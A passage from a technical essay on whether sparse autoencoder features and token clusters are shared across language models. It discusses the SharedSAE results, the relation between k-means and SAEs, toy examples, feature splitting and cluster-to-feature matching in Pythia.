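SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explain, and its features correlate between models about 1.8 times as strongly as features matched post hoc. A crosscoder explained only 57% of the variance. The universal SAE's most frequently active features did overlap between models, even though its median was 0.

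For a single token, the four encoders' separate selections shared an average of 59 of the 128 features, compared with about 3 when features were shuffled among others with similar frequencies. The shared features alone explained 72.5% of the variance, almost as much as the 74.6% explained by an equal number of each model's own strongest features. So the models mostly share the features that matter most for reconstruction and differ in the smaller details.

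Few features belonged to just one model. Of the 13,570 features that at least one encoder selected for 0.1% of tokens or more, 79% reached that level in all four models. Small samples can make features look more model-specific than they are. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features appeared to belong to one model, but only 305 of them still did in a sample of 100,000. A closer check of the least-correlated features found 24 that responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma-3.

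The evidence for shared meaning is less representative. Ognev and colleagues labeled 90 features separately in each of four models, and all four labels described the same concept for 88 of them. But they chose most of the candidate features partly because the features' activations agreed across models, so the rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower.

Matched features agreed less in their effects on the models' output. The researchers added a feature's direction to each model's vectors and listed the 30 tokens whose probabilities rose most. The median overlap between models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. This measure somewhat understates the agreement because it doesn't count translations. A geology feature, for example, promoted English words in Gemma-3 and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. In a separate test of 12 features, adding the directions of topic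 features often made the models write about those topics, but features that detect a particular kind of token, such as a month's name, never had this effect.

### How much of the agreement does the training create?

Comparing 0.79 with 0.43 is unfair because SharedSAE's training rewards agreement between models, while the training of separate SAEs does not. The shared dictionary's median is also slightly above the 0.77 for two separate SAEs on Qwen3 alone. This is probably an effect of the training, since four different models are unlikely to be more similar to each other than Qwen3 is to itself.

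A simpler explanation is that joint training removes arbitrary differences between dictionaries. In the months example, a joint dictionary would have to divide the circle in the same places for both models. If both models represented the months identically, the correlation would rise from 0.56 to 1 without any change in the models. To the extent that this explains the higher score, joint training corrects a flaw in post-hoc matching.

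But training could also create agreement that is weak evidence about how the models work. An encoder can construct a feature from any information it can read from a vector, even information that hardly affects the model's predictions. For example, if all four models retained the length of the previous word, the dictionary could include a shared feature for it. Because the dictionary must reconstruct each vector from 128 features, it has limited room for unimportant ones, but it can still include some.

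In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary without penalizing errors in reconstructing one model from another. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the median overlap among the 50 strongest positions fell from 20 to 10, which gives some idea of that penalty's influence. The remaining correlation was still subject to training pressure, because this version also made the models use a common set of active features.

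Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly rewards two of their three criteria for sharing: choosing the same features and giving them correlated strengths. They argue that it doesn't reward the third, that the features have the same meaning. This is only partly convincing, because they label a feature by reading the text that activates it most. If training makes a feature respond to the same text in every model, its labels will tend to agree as well.

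Their better reply was to train a dictionary on three of the models, freeze it, and fit only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of left-out model, the new model's reconstructions explained 98% as much variance as a dedicated SAE's, and the median correlation was still 0.79. The method worked about as well for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three of every four layers, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer.

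The left-out model did not influence which features the dictionary contained, so this test avoids one form of circularity. But the left-out model's encoder still learned from the features that the other models' encoders selected, which raises the correlation.

A rival method that the researchers include for comparison also avoids that problem. It gives the new model a decoder but no encoder, so all the feature strengths come from the other models. This explained about 80% as much variance as a dedicated SAE for Gemma-3, and about 88% as much for Qwen3.5. The other models' features therefore predict much of what the new model represents, even without an encoder trained to make the new model's features agree with theirs.

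The models also arrange their shared features somewhat similarly, which is further evidence of universality because the training objective doesn't directly reward it. Among the features that all four models used, SVCCA between the directions was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.31, compared with 0. The arrangements are still much less similar than the matching activations might suggest.

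The agreement also extends to text unlike the training data, with a median correlation of 0.72 on Wikipedia. It is still unclear how much agreement the method could extract from text alone. Training a shared dictionary on untrained copies of the four models would help to answer this, since any agreement between them would have to come from the text, the architectures or the method. Ognev and colleagues leave a measure of agreement independent of the shared training to future work.

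### What "quasi-universal" can mean

"Quasi-universal" can mean that many features recur but not all, or that features recur approximately. The first meaning fits features that detect single tokens, which often have almost exact counterparts. The second fits many of the more complex features, whose counterparts respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to the same examples.

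The measured share of universal features depends on the SAEs as well as the models. With separate SAEs, 35% of features in Ognev and colleagues' four models had a best correlation above 0.5, compared with 86% of the measured features when the same models were analyzed with the shared dictionary. Both percentages leave out the 17–20% of the variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct in these experiments.

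SAE features can therefore fairly be called "quasi-universal" in the sense that many have counterparts in other models that are active on largely the same tokens. The matches are closer for simple features and for models trained on the same text. There is weaker evidence that the counterparts have the same effects or the same geometric arrangement, so the term shouldn't imply either.

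## Would shared features imply shared clusters, or the reverse?

Neither implies the other. Two models with the same features can still group tokens differently, because clusters also depend on how strongly each model represents each feature. An SAE may also divide one group of tokens among several dictionary entries, so two models with the same clusters can have different SAE features. Some overlap is still likely in practice, since about half of Gordon and colleagues' clusters had a matching SAE feature.

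### K-means as a dictionary with one active entry

K-means is a cruder version of an SAE. It replaces a token's vector with the centre of its cluster, while an SAE replaces it with a sum of several directions. If the centres are treated as a dictionary, each token has exactly one active entry, with a strength of 1.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, state the relation formally. Let the columns of $W'$ be the cluster centres $\mu_c$, and let $z_i$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place for token $i$'s cluster. The reconstruction error that an SAE tries to reduce is then

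$$\sum_i\|x_i-W'z_i\|^2=\sum_c\ \sum_{i\in c}\|x_i-\mu_c\|^2$$

K-means minimises the right-hand side, so an SAE generalises k-means by allowing more active entries and variable strengths. The idea is older than SAEs for language models. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes k-means as an extreme case of dictionary learning, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats k-means as the sparsest of several dictionary methods for finding concepts in neural networks.

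SAEs also divide the space into regions. Many SAEs keep only the $K$ highest-scoring entries for each token. Budd and colleagues prove that the vectors with the same $K$ active entries fill a region with flat sides, much like the region around a k-means centre. A dictionary of six entries with two active gives at most 15 regions. For 32,768 entries with 128 active, the size that Ognev and colleagues used, the maximum has more than 360 digits. Almost every token could have its own region, but tokens in different regions can still share 127 of their 128 active features, a kind of partial overlap that k-means clusters don't have.

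The relation is exact only for k-means. HDBSCAN doesn't try to reconstruct vectors.

### The same features but different clusters

Suppose tokens vary in two independent features, plural and legal, which have perpendicular directions. In model A, the plural feature has length 3 and the legal feature has length 1. In model B, the lengths are the other way round. A text has 25 tokens of each kind:

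| Kind of token | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, not legal | table | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Plural, not legal | tables | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Singular, legal | plaintiff | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Plural, legal | plaintiffs | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

An SAE with one entry per feature describes both models perfectly. The plural feature is active on the same 50 tokens in both models, and so is the legal feature. Correlation ignores the difference in length, so both features have a correlation of 1 between the models.

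Suppose k-means sorts the tokens into two clusters. In model A, separating plurals from singulars gives a total squared error of 25, while separating legal tokens from the rest gives 225, so k-means makes the first split. In model B it makes the second. The ARI between the groupings is −0.01, and knowing a token's cluster in one model doesn't help to predict its cluster in the other. Clustering by angle instead of distance doesn't make the clusters match. After subtracting the average vector, "plaintiffs" in model A is 37 degrees from "tables" but 143 degrees from "plaintiff".

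With four clusters, k-means finds one for each kind of token in both models, so the disagreement disappears. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data. It finds all four groups in each model when neighbouring tokens of the same kind are less than about 0.6 units apart. When they are between about 0.6 and 1 unit apart, it finds two groups in each model, and the groups differ between the models. This assumes that each kind of token forms an evenly packed clump and that the minimum cluster size is large enough to ignore chance pairs.

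When there are many features, tokens can't form a separate cluster for every combination. Ten independent yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of tokens in a typical prompt. Any clusters must therefore group tokens that differ in some features, and the features with the longest vectors largely determine the grouping.

More generally, let $f_{ik}$ be the strength of feature $k$ on token $i$, and let $d_k$ be the feature's direction. If the features reconstruct the vectors exactly, the distance between two tokens satisfies

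$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=\sum_{k,l}(f_{ik}-f_{jk})(f_{il}-f_{jl})\;d_k\cdot d_l$$

Two models with the same feature strengths and the same inner products between feature directions must therefore have the same distances and clusters. Matching features by correlation establishes much less, because matched features can differ in scale and the correlation doesn't depend on their directions. The low RSA scores between real SAEs suggest that the arrangement of the directions often differs.

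### Do networks represent features so unequally?

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two independent features. The easy feature could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one needed a more complicated calculation. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. If each feature varied along a single direction and both were equally common, their lengths would differ by a factor of about 3, as in the example.

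The network's representations clustered clearly by the easy feature along the main directions of variation, while the hard feature had no visible effect there. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), moving a representation along the hard feature's direction still changed the network's answer about that feature, without changing its answer about the easy one. A feature can therefore matter to a model's computation without producing a visible cluster.

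Two models' clusters would disagree only if the models emphasised different features. The experiments suggest that networks often emphasise the same kinds of features, since features that were simpler or more common in the training data usually explained more variance. Two language models trained on similar text might therefore share clusters for simple distinctions, such as punctuation, even if not for subtler ones. This would fit the finding that SAE features for single tokens match best between models.

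The 2024 paper also reports exceptions in image networks trained to recognise the colour, texture and shape of objects. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, favoured shape, while those without them represented colour most strongly. Transformers all have residual connections, so this difference wouldn't separate two language models. But Lampinen and colleagues also found that the gap between the two features was smaller in networks that learned the hard feature first. Language models trained on different mixtures of text might learn features in different orders, although these experiments didn't test such models.

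An SAE might not find both features either. Its training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction, and leaving out the legal feature in model A would lose only 10% of the variance. If model A's SAE omitted "legal" and model B's omitted "plural", the features would differ between the models in the same way as the clusters.

Even an SAE that reconstructs everything might not have one entry for "plural" and one for "legal". *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) describes a toy model in which an SAE replaces two yes-or-no features with three that are never active together. Here the three would be "plural only", "legal only" and "both". The average token would have 0.75 active entries instead of 1, so a penalty on active entries favours this version. With at most one active entry per token, the SAE would in effect sort the tokens into four clusters.

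### The same clusters but different features

Suppose a 400-token text contains 30 tokens of base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Models A and B both place these 30 tokens in one cluster and the other 370 in another, so the ARI is 1. Model A's SAE has one feature for base64. Model B's SAE has three, for letters, digits and encoded text, and each is active on 10 of the 30 tokens. If every feature is either on or off, the correlation between model A's feature and each of model B's is only 0.56.

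The models themselves needn't differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites a real case of what researchers call feature splitting, in which a base64 feature from one SAE became these three features in a larger SAE. Adding together the three features in the example would restore the correlation to 1, but this doesn't always work. The paper also reports features in larger SAEs that combined several features from smaller ones.

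*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting concepts that contain narrower ones. Splitting is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the broad concept. A dictionary that is too small can instead merge features that often occur together into one entry, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls hedging.

Feature splitting can happen even when the data contain nothing but clusters. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a toy model whose data come from two equally common round clouds of points. A suitable random SAE with many features achieves a lower total loss than an SAE with one feature for each cloud, however strongly training penalises active features and however much data there is. Two SAEs could therefore describe the same two clusters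 with quite different sets of features.

Some splits do reflect structure in the model. The letters and digits in base64 might form separate groups within the larger cluster, and k-means would also divide them if it were set to find more clusters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise says that when an apostrophe feature splits into versions for different contexts, the narrower features could be real or could just improve the SAE's training score.

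### Half of the clusters match a feature

Gordon and colleagues grouped next-token predictions in Pythia-14M into 510 clusters by susceptibility, then compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M. They took the features from the larger model because no trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M. The SAEs came from Lan and colleagues and covered three layers, with 32,768 features in each.

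For each cluster, the researchers sampled up to 30 predictions and ran Pythia-70M on about 60 tokens of text around each predicted token. They counted a feature as unusually active if its strength on that token was at least 0.1 and no lower than the 90th percentile of its strengths in the surrounding text. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active for at least 80% of the sampled predictions (24 when there were 30). Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

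The researchers then tested each matched feature on predictions from 20 other clusters chosen at random. Almost all the features passed the test on fewer than 5% of these predictions. For instance, the feature that matched the cluster of "True" and "False" answers passed on 90% of that cluster's predictions and 0.2% of those from the other clusters.

These baselines show that the matched features aren't active everywhere, but not how many random groups of predictions would have a match. Groups with nothing in common would probably match rarely, since few features are active on 80% of unrelated tokens. As with the conductance scores, random groups with the same tokens as the clusters would be a stricter comparison. The test measures features after the model has read the predicted token, so a feature that detects "(" would match any group of predictions of "(". Many SAE features detect a single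 token, and many of the clusters contain only a few different tokens, so this could explain a good part of the 50.8%.

The feature matched to a cluster of opening brackets after function names passed for 93.3% of that cluster's predictions and 4.3% of those in the comparison clusters. But most comparison clusters contain other tokens, so the feature may respond to opening brackets in general, not specifically to those after function names. Testing it on Gordon and colleagues' separate cluster of brackets before multiple-choice options would be more informative.

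The rule also works in only one direction, since a feature must cover most of a cluster but can also be active elsewhere. A feature active on 1% of the 780,000 predictions would be active on 7,800, eight times as many as the average cluster contains. Even if each of the 259 clusters matched a different feature, the matches would account for only about 0.3% of the SAEs' 98,304 features.

Gordon and colleagues warn against treating the match rate as evidence of a one-to-one correspondence. If a prediction reflects several patterns, it might match a feature for only one of them, or its cluster might capture a different one. The unmatched half is also hard to interpret because the clusters and features come from different models.

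In word tests on one model, Bolik and colleagues found that cosine similarity and the overlap between active SAE features ranked words similarly, but not identically, within human categories such as "bird". This suggests that active features preserve much of the geometry. But the researchers didn't compare the clusters from the two measures, so it isn't clear how many would stay the same.

### Settings, seeds and samples

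Clusters and features both depend on the method. A researcher can get narrower clusters by setting k-means to find more of them, and narrower features by training a larger dictionary. Gordon and colleagues report that their clusters were robust to reasonable changes in settings, though other settings could move the boundaries. If one model's clusters or features are much finer than another's, the models may seem to differ more than they do.

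Small changes in a token's vector can also change its cluster or its active features. A token near the edge of a cluster might move to another, and a barely active feature might switch off. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, typically 20–60% of the noun's active features disappeared. Of the lost features that had been active at some earlier layer, about 80% had a score near zero on the noun, so they were close to switching on.

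Both kinds of comparison need a ceiling from retrained models, but Lampinen and colleagues caution that disagreement between two such models isn't necessarily noise. In their experiments, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled a network trained on easier tasks, even though they had all learned the hard tasks reliably. Networks can represent a complicated feature in several incompatible ways, so a low ceiling could mean that retrained models compute the same thing but represent it differently.

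The analogy fails when the sample of tokens changes. Suppose the text in the plural and legal example is a contract in which every token is legal. The legal feature no longer varies, so k-means separates plurals from singulars in both models, and the ARI rises from about 0 to 1. Neither model has changed. An SAE would give each token the same features as before, because a trained dictionary is fixed and encodes every vector without reference to the rest of the sample. (The text used to train the SAE does affect which features it learns.)

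Corpus clusters can be fixed in a similar way. Once k-means has found its centres, a researcher can assign new tokens to them without moving the centres, and can reuse a cluster's label as with an SAE feature. In-text clusters can't be reused because each prompt produces new ones. An SAE can also describe the tokens that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered, so two models could share features on tokens that belong to no cluster in either model.
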